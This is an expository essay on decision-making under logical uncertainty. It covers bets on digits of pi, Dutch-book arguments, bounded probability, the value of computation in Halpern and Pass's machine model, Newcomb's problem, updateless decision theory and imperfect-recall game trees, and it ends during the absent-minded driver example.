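# Simplified models for decision problems that involve logical uncertainty

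## What it means to decide without knowing the logical facts

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic or mathematics already settles, such as the value of a distant digit of pi, the output of a long computer program, or whether a large number is prime. A person could in principle resolve it by thinking alone, unlike uncertainty about tomorrow's weather. Decision theory, the formal study of how to choose well, has mostly assumed that the decision-maker has no logical uncertainty.

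L. J. Savage, one of the statisticians who built the theory of personal probability (probability as one person's degree of confidence), showed how odd that assumption is with the example of a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, Savage wrote, this person would "have to compute that digit", even where the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up this passage and observed that the same problem arises for the logical consequences of anything a person knows.

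Suppose that a ticket costs $2 and pays $10 if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Someone who has not computed the digit and knows no shortcut will probably give each of the ten possible digits the same chance, value the ticket at $1 and decline it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) counts it as a mark of good reasoning to give such a claim a probability of about 10% when there is no efficient way to guess the digit, even though doing so violates the standard rules of probability.

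### Why ordinary probability has no room for the doubt

A entails B when B holds in every possible case in which A holds. The cases of B then include all the cases of A, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and P(A) is at most P(B). If B is a theorem, it holds in every possible case, so every statement entails it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Since the person is certain that 1 + 1 = 2, B must also have probability 1.

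Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the digit. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, the claim that it is a 7 follows from arithmetic, and the person must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, arithmetic implies that the claim is false, and the person must give it probability 0, so a probability of one in ten is wrong in either case. The rule applies even if the person hasn't noticed the entailment, which is why philosophers say that the theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner who obeys it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

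An obvious fix is to apply the rule only once somebody has proved the entailment, and several authors, including Hacking, have proposed versions of this. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this does not settle which probabilities the person should hold before there is a proof, and the person with the $2 ticket needs those probabilities.

The usual support for such a strong demand is a betting argument that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. In this argument, a person's probability for a statement is the price at which that person will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A Dutch book is a set of trades at those prices that loses the person money in every possible outcome. A bookmaker can make one against anyone who prices A above B even though A entails B. The bookmaker sells this person the ticket on A, buys the ticket on B and keeps the difference.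 If A is true, the bookmaker has to pay out $1, but B is then also true, so the ticket on B brings the $1 back.

The same argument goes much further with the digit of pi. Suppose the person pays 10 cents for a ticket on 7 and the digit is 3. The loss occurs in every logically possible outcome, because only one outcome is logically possible. Anyone who is not logically omniscient is therefore exposed to a Dutch book of de Finetti's kind. As the philosopher Ellery Eells concluded, and Garrabrant and colleagues repeat, the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the other party does not.

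This supports the demand less well than it may seem to. A bookmaker who has peeked at a coin can also take money from someone who prices heads at 50 cents, and nobody calls that price irrational, since the coin could have landed the other way. The digit, however, could not have been different, so under de Finetti's definition an advantage in computing time is enough to show that the other person's beliefs are faulty. Hacking and Eells both wanted a weaker condition, and Garrabrant and colleagues adopt one that considers only betting strategies a computer can construct efficiently. The original argument describes an ideal for a reasoner with unlimited time and offers no usable advice to the person with the $2 ticket.

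### Where a logical fact enters a decision

In Savage's example, the logical fact only determines the payoff. The digit does not depend on who bets on it, and no one else in the example has formed a view about the bettor. A theory that supplied sensible probabilities between 0 and 1 and a way to account for the effort of computing would handle the case completely.

Deciding is harder when the unknown logical fact is the agent's own output. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the difference with two characters in *Embedded Agency*. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, which is an empirical question, but he always knows how a given game will respond to a given input, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she wants to improve. She is smaller than the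 environment, and her action is a fact about it. If Emmy is a deterministic program, her action is a logical fact that anyone, including Emmy, could derive with her source code and enough time.

An agent that already knows what it will do has trouble evaluating its other options. Suppose Emmy can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and has already worked out that she will take the $10. To compare the options, she still needs a value for taking the $5. The common method is to condition on the action, which means dividing the probability of "Emmy takes the $5 and the result is good" by the probability of "Emmy takes the $5". Both probabilities are zero, so the result is undefined. She needs a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would follow if a logical fact were different. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein call such claims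 counterpossibles and hold that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments has to include an account of them.

A logical fact about the agent can also matter because another party has already computed it, or something close to it. An environment larger than the agent can contain copies of the agent and predictors that have studied it. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, the same calculation determines what both do. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether each robot should then act as though it controlled both. The best-known problem of this type involves a predictor instead of a copy.

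### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces two boxes, one containing $1,000 and the other containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the second. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the second box if and only if it predicted the agent would take only that box.

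| | Forecast: second box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the second box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dominance argument favours taking both boxes. The money is already in place, so whichever column is the actual one, taking both yields $1,000 more. The expected-utility argument weighs each outcome by its probability given the choice, and it favours taking one box if the predictor is accurate enough. If the predictor is right with probability 0.99, whichever choice the agent makes, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. One box has the higher average as long as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. After Martin Gardner wrote about the puzzle in *Scientific American*, Nozick tallied the first 148 letters from people who tried to resolve it. Of these, 89 favoured one box and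 37 favoured both (Gardner 1974, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*).

Many of those readers argued that dominance reasoning fails when the state of the world is correlated with the choice. Nozick had considered and rejected that reply in his essay, using cases like this one. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills people in their middle thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The son would enjoy academic life more than professional baseball, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene. Choosing baseball for that reason would be absurd, since his career cannot change who his father was. So correlation alone does not defeat dominance, and the one-boxer has to explain how the forecast differs from the gene.

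Logical facts can explain the difference. Suppose that the agent is a program and that the predictor made the forecast by running a copy of it. The forecast and the choice are then the same logical fact, computed twice, so they cannot differ. If the program outputs "both boxes", it did so in the predictor's run as well. The son's reasoning, by contrast, did not produce the gene. AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* makes this distinction for a similar puzzle, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. It argues that the agent should ignore the correlation with the lesion because the lesion, unlike the predictor's act, does not depend on the agent's code. One reader replied that this "seems like cheating", and the complaint has some force, because the puzzle stipulates that the lesion influences the choice and the solution ignores that influence.

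Newcomb himself suggested a variant in which the payoff also depends on a mathematical fact. The predictor leaves a slip of paper with an integer on it in the second box, and the agent gets the million only if the integer is prime. In Gardner's column, Nozick explains how people who think the choice affects the past can account for this. They can say that the choice would affect which number the predictor wrote, but not whether that number is prime. The two facts need separate treatment because an agent may be unsure whether the number is prime in the same way that Savage's bettor is unsure about a digit, while its uncertainty about what the predictor wrote is connected to its uncertainty about itself.

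### Policies and updateless choice

In one family of answers to Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses a policy instead of a single action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might make. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends the policy that is best by the agent's earlier probabilities, and the agent keeps to it even after learning more.

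Parfit's hitchhiker shows how this differs from ordinary practice. A traveller stranded in the desert meets a driver who predicts people reliably and will give a lift only to someone who will pay on arrival. In AlephNeil's numbers, staying in the desert is worth 0, a free ride 10 and a ride with payment 9. A traveller who decides in town, using everything known by then, compares 10 with 9 and does not pay. The driver foresees this and refuses the lift. A traveller who compares policies from the outset sees that paying yields 9 and not paying yields 0, and so pays. If the driver is imperfect and reads each type of traveller correctly with probability q, paying is worth 9q and not paying is worth 10(1 − q), so paying is better once q exceeds 10/19, or about 53%. The same comparison of policies favours taking only one box in Newcomb's problem.

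To choose updatelessly, an agent needs earlier probabilities to go back to. These are easy to supply for a coin toss but not for a digit of pi, because by the two-step argument a coherent reasoner's earliest probabilities already give the true digit probability 1. Giving the agent some state of ignorance about the digit is not enough either. Calculating a digit changes the agent's probabilities much as looking at a coin does, so an agent that wants to choose before it learns more would also have to choose before it thinks more, even though it needs to think to work out a good policy.

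In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) named policy selection and logical counterfactuals as two recent insights that pointed towards promising research. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant still listed as an open problem how to combine updateless choice, which is thoroughly Bayesian, with logical uncertainty, which is much less Bayesian. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) still compared several versions of updateless decision theory.

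### Slepnev's question

Researchers who lack a general theory can still look for special cases they can solve exactly. Benja Fallenstein did this in a post called *SUDT*, short for "simple updateless decision theory". Fallenstein described it as a toy and "most definitely not a replacement" for the full theory. It was meant to let people set up and solve a class of puzzles without formal logic.

In February 2014, Vladimir Slepnev replied under the pen name cousin_it with *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, which replaced Fallenstein's toy model with an equivalent one from standard game theory. The model is a game tree for one player. Some nodes are chance events with given probabilities, others are decisions, and each end point has a utility. Decision nodes are sorted into groups, and the player cannot tell apart nodes in the same group. The solution is the strategy with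 the highest expected utility. Slepnev showed that this model gives the updateless answer to several puzzles, but he also noted two that it cannot handle. The first is a version of counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks the agent for money after the agent loses a coin toss that could have made it rich. The model lacks the detail to represent this problem when a logical fact replaces the coin. The second is Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction. Slepnev closed by asking whether other problems that involve logical uncertainty "could also be solved by some simplified model".

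A simplified model here generally means a fully specified formal setting in which someone can calculate or prove the recommended choice. Slepnev noted that it would be easy to write his own model as a program that solves puzzles automatically. He compared it with Patrick LaVictoire's work on modal agents, which made certain problems solvable by computer by replacing a search through proofs with modal logic. The model may cover few problems and assume things that no real agent could have, but it may not leave the difficult step to the reader's intuition. When a commenter, lackofcheese, offered game trees for the two problems that Slepnev had set aside, Slepnev accepted that the tree for the mugging gave the right answer, but objected that logical uncertainty "has to be tackled head on, rather than kept unspecified behind diagrams".

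### Four questions to put to a model

One question that exchange raises about any proposal is whether the uncertainty ranges over single sentences, the outputs of one program, or whole worlds. The commenter's tree for the mugging had two equally weighted branches, one for each result of a logical coin (a logical fact used in place of a coin toss, such as whether a certain digit of pi is even). Slepnev's problem with it was that one of the two worlds is logically inconsistent. If the agent in that world calculated the digit by a second method, would it get the same result? A model that puts weight on such a world has to specify what else is true there.

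How a model represents thinking and the effort it takes also matters, and this was Savage's original question. A model can attach a penalty to each computation, limit the agent's time or the length of the proofs it considers, or let beliefs improve from one day to the next. A model that leaves out thinking can't be used to determine whether the digit is worth computing.

The agent must also assign values to the actions it does not take. This is easy in a game tree, because whoever draws the tree includes the branches the player will not follow and writes a utility at the end of each. An agent that derives its options from a description of the world, and can find itself in that description, is not given these branches and utilities, and it runs into Emmy's 0/0 or something worse.

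Slepnev's trees keep the answers calculable by leaving out the problem of finding where the agent's decision occurs. The modeller must already know every such place, including the one inside the predictor, and must group those nodes by hand. The commenter who drew the extra trees acknowledged this limitation, conceding that a diagram can have an uncontroversial best strategy and still not answer the underlying question unless a theory also explains why the diagram should look that way and not another.

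## Plain bets: limited probabilities and a price on computing

The simplest decision that involves logical uncertainty is a bet like Savage's, on a digit of pi that nobody's forecast depends on. The bettor needs only sensible probabilities and a way to account for the cost of computing. Savage complained mainly about the cost, but the probabilities have to come first, because the bettor needs them to estimate what he might gain from a calculation.

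### Probabilities that respect only what the bettor has worked out

In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. A case stays open until the person has ruled it out, and a Dutch book counts against the person only if they would lose money in every open case. Someone who prices each of the ten tickets on the 87,653rd digit of pi at 10 cents therefore passes this test. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can still win, but no set of trades at those prices would make the bettor lose in all ten of their open cases.

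The prices must still add up to $1. If they totaled $1.10, the bookmaker could sell the bettor all ten tickets for a sure profit of 10 cents, and the bettor could see this without knowing anything about pi. If the bettor then proves that the digit is odd, the prices of the tickets on even digits must drop to zero and the other five prices must add up to $1. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) uses a similar example about the 10^100th digit. Someone who knows only that this digit is odd will naturally give each of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 a probability of one in five.

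Hacking does not assume that a person who knows A, and knows that A implies B, also knows B, because the person may never have connected the two facts. This is realistic, but it makes the standard easy to meet. A bettor who never draws any conclusions never rules anything out, so their prices meet the standard even when a minute's thought would correct them.

Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, explicitly limits the person to a finite stock of sentences and a finite stock of inferences that connect them. The probabilities have to agree only with those inferences. For example, a person who is asked whether 2,021,027 is prime and has not looked at the digits might start at 6.9%, because around one in 14.5 numbers of that size is prime. The last digit is 7, which rules out 2 and 5 as factors and raises the probability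 to about 17%. The digits add up to 14, which rules out 3 and raises it to about 26%. If the person then learns that 1,009 × 2,003 = 2,021,027 and adds that product to the stock, the only acceptable probability is 0.

Each of those figures was reasonable given the inferences available at the time, even though the first two steps moved the person away from the truth. More reasoning improves a bettor's prospects on average, but it can mislead on a particular question.

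Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) take a different approach in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* They keep the classical standard, under which anyone unsure about a digit of pi is incoherent, and measure how incoherent the person is. The measure compares the loss that a bookmaker can guarantee with the amount of money at stake. Suppose that a person pays 60 cents for a ticket on "the digit is even" and another 60 cents for a ticket on "the digit is odd". The two tickets cost $1.20 and return exactly $1, so the person is sure to lose 20 cents. Each ticket puts $1 at stake between the two parties, which makes the rate of loss 10%. At 90 cents a ticket the rate would be 40%. (There are other ways to count the money at stake, and they give different rates.)

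This measure is graded, whereas de Finetti's test gives only pass or fail. Suppose the digit is 3. A bettor who sells the ticket on 3 for 10 cents is sure to lose 90 cents of the dollar at stake, while one who sells it for 50 cents is sure to lose only 50. The second bettor is closer to the truth and has the lower rate. But neither bettor can calculate that rate without first computing the digit, so on a question like this the measure is more useful to an observer than to the person deciding what to bet.

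### Where the numbers come from

Hacking's rule and Gaifman's both allow a price of 10 cents for each digit, but they also allow 91 cents for the digit 7 and 1 cent for each of the others, so a bettor needs some other reason to prefer one set of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues made the same objection to waiting for proofs.

The logician Kurt Gödel thought that mathematicians could sometimes estimate such probabilities. His example, which MacFie quotes, is the claim that for every n there is a nonzero digit between the nth and the n²th digits of pi. Gödel held that its probability approaches 1 as people verify it for larger and larger n. George Boolos, commenting on the passage, wondered for which n the probability would exceed 0.999, and whether the question made sense.

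MacFie judges a forecasting method by how well it does over a whole class of questions rather than on a single statement. If the only question is whether one particular number is prime, the best possible forecast is the truth, and a trivial program that prints the right answer produces it with almost no computation. A standard that rewards accuracy and low computation would therefore always pick that program, which doesn't help someone who does not know which program it is.

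To do this he uses scoring rules, which penalise a forecast according to how far it was from the truth. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the distance between the forecast and 1 if the statement is true, or 0 if it is false. The best forecast depends heavily on how the modeller combines the penalties. If a method is judged by its worst result, MacFie notes, the best policy is to forecast 1/2 for everything, unless the method can solve every case exactly. A forecast of 1/2 always has a penalty of 0.25, and any other forecast short of certainty has a larger penalty for one of the two answers. If the modeller instead averages over the numbers that come up in practice, and 7% of them are prime, a constant forecast of 7% has an average penalty of about 0.065. Averaging rewards the sort of background knowledge the bettor used for 2,021,027.

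The drawback of this approach is that someone has to decide which class a question belongs to and how often each member comes up. MacFie accepts that people may disagree about these choices, and so about the resulting probabilities. He also limits the approach to questions that a computer could settle in principle, because a bet on a statement with neither a proof nor a refutation would never pay out. For a single bet on a digit, a probability of one in ten is enough to start with. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, aim for a much more general method, an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines it over time.

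### What a calculation is worth

Suppose someone offers a bet on whether a distant digit of pi is even. A right answer pays $10, a wrong answer costs $10, and passing pays $1. The bettor has no idea which answer is right, so they give each a probability of one half.

| Option | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Guess | 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $10 = $0 |
| Pass | $1 |
| Compute the digit at a cost of $4 | $10 − $4 = $6 |
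| Compute the digit at a cost of $9.50 | $10 − $9.50 = $0.50 |
| Use a $2 method that is right 80% of the time | 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $10 − $2 = $4 |

The exact computation beats passing at any cost below $9 and beats the rough method at any cost below $6. If it costs $4, the bettor should do it. If it costs $9.50, the bettor should use the rough method, or pass if there is none. The bettor therefore no longer has to compute the digit regardless of cost, a requirement that Savage found odd.

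The value of a computation is the amount by which its result is expected to improve the choice, before subtracting the cost. For the exact computation this is $9 at first, since the bettor would otherwise pass and get $1. After the bettor has used the rough method, answering at 80% confidence is worth $6 (the $2 is gone either way), so an exact answer would add only $4. If the exact computation costs exactly $4, it makes no difference whether the bettor continues.

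The expected result also depends on what the rough method does when it fails to find a proof. Suppose it finds a proof of the right answer in 60% of cases and, in the rest, runs out of time and guesses. It is right 80% of the time, because half of the guesses succeed. If the bettor changes only what happens when time runs out, so that the method passes instead of guessing, the expected result rises from $4 to 0.6 × $10 + 0.4 × $1 − $2 = $4.40.

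The same arithmetic applies to a program that plays board games by simulating possible continuations but has time for only some of them. Suppose the program estimates a 60% chance of winning with move A and 55% with move B. One more simulation would reveal whether B's true chance is 70% or 40%, which are equally likely. If it is 70%, the program switches to B and gains ten percentage points. If it is 40%, the program stays with A and gains nothing, so the simulation is worth five points on average. A third move, C, has a true chance somewhere between 20% and 40%. However uncertain the program is within that range, simulating C is worth nothing, because no result could make C the best move.

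### Choosing a machine instead of an answer

In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), Halpern and Pass turn this kind of comparison into a general model. Their decision-maker chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer program, and the machine then produces the answer. In their main example, the decision-maker sees a number and has to say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. Many people would pass on all but the easy numbers. (Fast tests for primality exist, so Halpern and Pass assume that the decision-maker has no computer.)

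The decision-maker has a set of machines to choose from. The number to be tested is the input t, and a state s stands for everything the decision-maker is unsure about. Pr(s, t) is the probability of that combination. Two functions describe what a machine M does in each case: O(M, s, t) is its output and C(M, s, t) is its complexity. Complexity can mean running time, memory, the size of the machine or even how hard the machine is to think of. The utility u depends on the state, the input, the output and the complexity, so the expected utility of a machine is

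EU(M) = Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t)),

where the sum runs over all states and inputs. The decision-maker picks the machine with the highest total.

Halpern and Pass use smaller payoffs when they formalise the primality example. The input is a number below 2^40. The complexity c is 0 if the machine finishes within 2^20 steps and 10 if it takes longer, so the step limit acts as a hard deadline. A correct answer is worth 10 − c and a pass is worth 1 − c. Suppose the decision-maker thinks that a certain machine is always right but has only a two-thirds chance of finishing in time. A late answer is worth 10 − 10 = 0, so the machine's expected value is 2/3 × 10, or about 6.7. A second machine runs the same test but stops at the deadline and passes if it has no answer. Its expected value is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 1 = 7, so it is the better choice.

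Some of the states in this model are impossible. Whether a number is prime and how many steps a given machine takes on it are both mathematical facts, but Halpern and Pass include states in which a composite number counts as prime or a machine halts sooner than it really does. Without these states, they could not represent a decision-maker who is mistaken about such facts.

Slepnev objected to the game tree for counterfactual mugging because one of its branches describes an inconsistent world. Halpern and Pass can mostly ignore that problem because, for this bet, a state has to specify only what each available machine outputs, how long it takes and whether the answer counts as correct. Nobody in the example derives anything else from the false claim that the number is prime, so the state doesn't need to describe the rest of arithmetic.

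The model also needs a rule about when the decision-maker picks a machine. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, point out that if the decision-maker picks after seeing the number, one of two trivial machines is always best: the one that immediately outputs "prime" if the number is prime, and the one that immediately outputs "not prime" if it isn't. This problem led MacFie to judge methods over a whole class of questions. Halpern and colleagues mention the option of making the decision-maker choose before seeing the number, but they also rely on the states. A person looking at a particular number can be sure that the machine that outputs "prime" is fast and still think it has only a 26% chance of being right.

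### Paying for help with a computation

In ordinary decision theory, the value of information is how much better a choice is expected to be if the information is learned first. Halpern and Pass noticed that this can give the wrong result when the information helps only with a computation. In their example, a safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning the number is worth $1,000,000. The lock has a 40-digit binary combination, and somebody offers to sell the first 20 digits. Each possible secret number would still have a probability of one in a thousand after the buyer learned these digits, so the standard calculation gives them no value.

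In the machine model, the first 20 digits are worth almost the full million dollars. If there is time to try 2^20 combinations, or about a million, the chance of opening the safe without help is 2^20 out of 2^40, and the attempt is worth about 95 cents. With the first 20 digits, only 2^20 combinations remain, so the safe will certainly open. Halpern and Pass calculate the value of the digits as the expected utility of the best machine after learning them minus that of the best machine before.

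In the primality example, the result of this calculation depends heavily on how the numbers are chosen. If every number below 2^40 is equally likely, only about one in 27 is prime. A machine that always outputs "not prime" then has an expected utility close to 10, so paying for a perfect algorithm would be a waste of money. If primes and composites are equally likely, the best available machine probably has an expected utility of little more than 1, because it will usually run out of time and pass. Halpern and Pass put the value of learning a perfect algorithm in that case at close to 9, and the bettor in the table above would gain the same amount from a free answer.

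Their framework can also show that an offer of information is worth less when using it requires hard computation. Suppose that correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100 pays 100. An informant who will truthfully answer seven yes-or-no questions is worth 99 to the guesser, since seven questions are enough to find the number and a blind guess is worth 1 on average. Another informant multiplies two large primes and promises to reveal the number if the guesser can factor the product. This offer would also be worth 99 if computing were free, but it is worth nothing or nearly nothing if factoring is as hard as most people believe.

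### Stopping early in practice

Halpern and Pass use the model to explain some well-documented habits in human decision-making, including giving too much weight to early evidence. In their set-up, a person has to guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1. The person can read signals about the bit, each correct with some probability above one half, but reading each one slightly lowers the person's utility.

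Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time, a correct guess pays 1, and reading a signal costs 0.02. The person guesses the answer given by the majority of the signals they read.

| Signals read | Chance of a correct guess | Chance minus reading cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.737 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.734 |

If the person has to fix the number of signals in advance, five is the best choice. The person then won't read any evidence after the fifth signal, however strongly it points the other way. If the first three signals agree, the person can stop there, because the next two cannot change the majority. Leaving evidence unread can also move two people who start with different opinions further apart. Early evidence may lead one of them to decide that further reading isn't worthwhile, while the other continues and finds stronger evidence for the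 opposite view.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied a real case, the choice of health insurance at Harvard. When the university offered new plans, older faculty members who already had a plan enrolled in the new ones much less often than new faculty did. One of their several explanations was that comparing plans takes effort. Someone with an acceptable plan may reasonably skip the comparison, while someone without a plan has to make it anyway. They also found that people were sometimes more likely to keep their existing plan when there were more alternatives. Halpern and Pass can reproduce this by assuming that the effort of starting the comparison grows with the number of plans.

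These examples show that a cost of thinking could produce the behaviour, but not that it does. Halpern and Pass choose the costs to fit, and they keep the complexity function abstract so that it can express many intuitions. A modeller with that much freedom can explain a wide range of behaviour after the fact. Stronger support would require measuring the cost of thinking separately and then using it to predict when people stop thinking.

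Economists have also studied agents whose computation is limited but not charged for. Halpern and colleagues trace that approach to Abraham Neyman, and the practice of charging for computation to Ariel Rubinstein. In the limited version, the agent is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Halpern and colleagues built a family of these automata for an environment that changes over time. As the number of states grows, the expected payoff gets as close as one likes to the best possible, provided the environment changes rarely enough. The same automata reproduce how people behaved in a set of experimental tasks by Erev, Ert and Roth. For the bet on pi, a limit would only remove some rows from the table. A price is more informative because it lets the bettor compare the options that remain affordable.

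### Deciding whether to think

The bettor in the worked example knew what each method would cost and how often it would succeed, but finding that out can take effort too. Suppose the exact computation may cost either $4 or $9.50, and the bettor considers both equally likely. Starting it without checking is worth $3.25 on average, so the bettor would do better with the rough method, which is worth $4. A bettor who checks the cost first can use the exact computation when it costs $4, for a gain of $6, and the rough method otherwise, for a gain of $4. That averages $5, so the check is worth up to $1. Calculating the value of the check also takes some effort, which may not be worthwhile.

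Economists and philosophers call this the regress problem. A theory on which people should limit their thinking seems to give them another problem to think about, and then another about that one. Halpern and Pass's decision-maker avoids the regress only because the model attaches no penalty to comparing all the available machines. MacFie explicitly sets the problem aside by assuming that the model's builder can always analyse the methods in it, on the grounds that uncertainty about this would create a regress and make the model much more complicated.

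In *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, Schwarz describes a related puzzle. An agent can go left, go right, or first calculate the expected utility of each direction and then take the better one. Whichever direction is better, the agent could have taken it immediately, without calculating. Decision theory therefore seems to imply that nobody should ever calculate an expected utility if the calculation itself lowers utility at all.

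That argument compares the calculation with the best option, but the agent may not know which option is best. If one direction is worth $10 and the other nothing, and the agent can't tell which is which, it values guessing at $5 and paying $1 to find out at $9. Standard theory cannot describe this agent, because expected utilities follow by arithmetic from the probabilities and utilities the agent already has. So the puzzle depends on logical omniscience and goes away if the agent can be uncertain about its own expected utilities.

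The regress is harder to dismiss. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, raises it against a common practice in economics. Economists often model people with limited rationality by assuming that they choose the best decision procedure, which seems to bring back the unlimited rationality the model was meant to remove. Assuming instead that people choose the best procedure for choosing a procedure has the same problem.

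Lipman replies that the regress can be followed all the way by continuing it transfinitely, to levels beyond every finite one. The result, properly interpreted, is a model of how the agent perceives its options, which include every way it could refine its perceptions. An agent that believes more thought would help can already compare the option "think more" with acting now. Lipman argues that once the model includes every option of this kind, the agent must surely choose the one it perceives as best. It is therefore consistent to describe limited rationality as an optimal choice, as long as "optimal" refers to the agent's own perception.

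This answers the charge of inconsistency but gives the bettor little help. An agent may choose the best option according to its beliefs even when those beliefs are badly wrong. For instance, it may greatly overestimate how long a computation will take and pass on a bet it could easily have won. The reply also doesn't give people a procedure for working through infinitely many levels. In practice they stop after a level or two, and Lipman's result doesn't show whether they stop in the right place. In philosophy, *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) treats the regress as a paradox that still needs a solution.

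### Why it matters that the digit stays fixed

Halpern and Pass's formula gives each state a probability that does not depend on which machine the decision-maker chooses, so a machine can affect the result only through its output and complexity. This is right for a bet on pi, because the digit is the same whether the bettor computes it, uses a rough method or guesses. The bettor can therefore evaluate every machine, including those that will never run, against the same set of possible digits.

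Even basic results can fail once other people's choices depend on how the agent reasons. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. In ordinary game theory, every game with finitely many players and moves has one if the players may randomise. Halpern and Pass (2015), in *Algorithmic rationality*, show that such a game may have no equilibrium when computation lowers a player's payoff.

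For example, suppose that choosing at random in rock paper scissors takes slightly more effort than always playing the same move. Against a random opponent, all three moves do equally well, so a player saves effort by settling on one of them. The opponent can then settle on the move that beats it. This gives the first player a reason to switch, so they never reach a stable pair of strategies.

With a predictor, the trouble appears even though only one agent is choosing. Suppose a modeller applies the formula to Newcomb's problem with two states, one in which the second box contains the million, with probability q, and one in which it is empty. Whatever q is, a machine that takes both boxes has expected winnings $1,000 higher than one that takes only the second box, as in the dominance argument. The formula therefore recommends taking both boxes, even if the predictor made the forecast by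 running the machine that the agent chooses. In that case q should be 1 for the machine that takes only the second box and 0 for the machine that takes both, but the formula uses the same q for both machines.

The modeller can get the opposite recommendation by using "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong" as the states. If the predictor is accurate enough, the formula then reproduces the expected-utility argument for taking one box. But the modeller has settled the disagreement by choosing how to describe the states, before any machine has run, whereas the example with the digit of pi involved no such choice.

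## Game trees that treat the logical fact as a coin toss

A game tree can include what Halpern and Pass's formula leaves out of Newcomb's problem, the link between the agent's choice and the forecast. The modeller draws two decisions in a row. The predictor runs a copy of the agent, and the copy makes the first decision. If the copy takes only the second box, the predictor puts the million in it. The agent then makes the second decision. Neither the copy nor the agent can tell which of the two it is, so both have to follow the same rule. If the rule is to take only the second box with probability p, the expected winnings are

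1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

This is highest when p is 1, so the agent should always take one box. The modeller drew the forecast as one of the agent's own decisions, so p replaces the fixed probability q from the formula.

### The parts of the tree

Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, used the trees of standard game theory. Each tree starts at a root and ends at leaves. Decision nodes that the player cannot tell apart form an information set, and all the nodes in a set offer the same actions.

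A behavioural strategy gives a probability to each action in each information set, and the player makes a new random draw on every visit. The chance of ending at a particular leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. The value of a strategy x, which the player tries to maximise, is therefore

U(x) = Σ u(z) × (product of the probabilities on the path to z),

where the sum runs over all leaves z and u(z) is the utility at z.

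A player has perfect recall if their current information set determines all their earlier information sets and actions. A player without perfect recall is absentminded if a single path can pass through the same information set twice, as in the tree for Newcomb's problem.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, allow imperfect recall to have causes other than a bad memory. A driver may remember every intersection perfectly and still be unable to infer that the current one is the 17th, a limit on reasoning that comes close to logical uncertainty. The player can also represent an organisation whose members act at different times on the same instructions. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, add the case of a program that runs in many places at once,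 or in a simulation as well as in the real world.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's main example is a driver who sits in a bar and plans the trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If the driver passes both, the trip ends at a motel, worth 1. The driver will not be able to tell the two exits apart or remember having passed one.

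A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. Suppose instead that the driver continues with probability p at each intersection. The chance of getting home is p(1 − p) and the chance of ending at the motel is p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3 at each intersection, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each intersection is almost as good, at 1.25.

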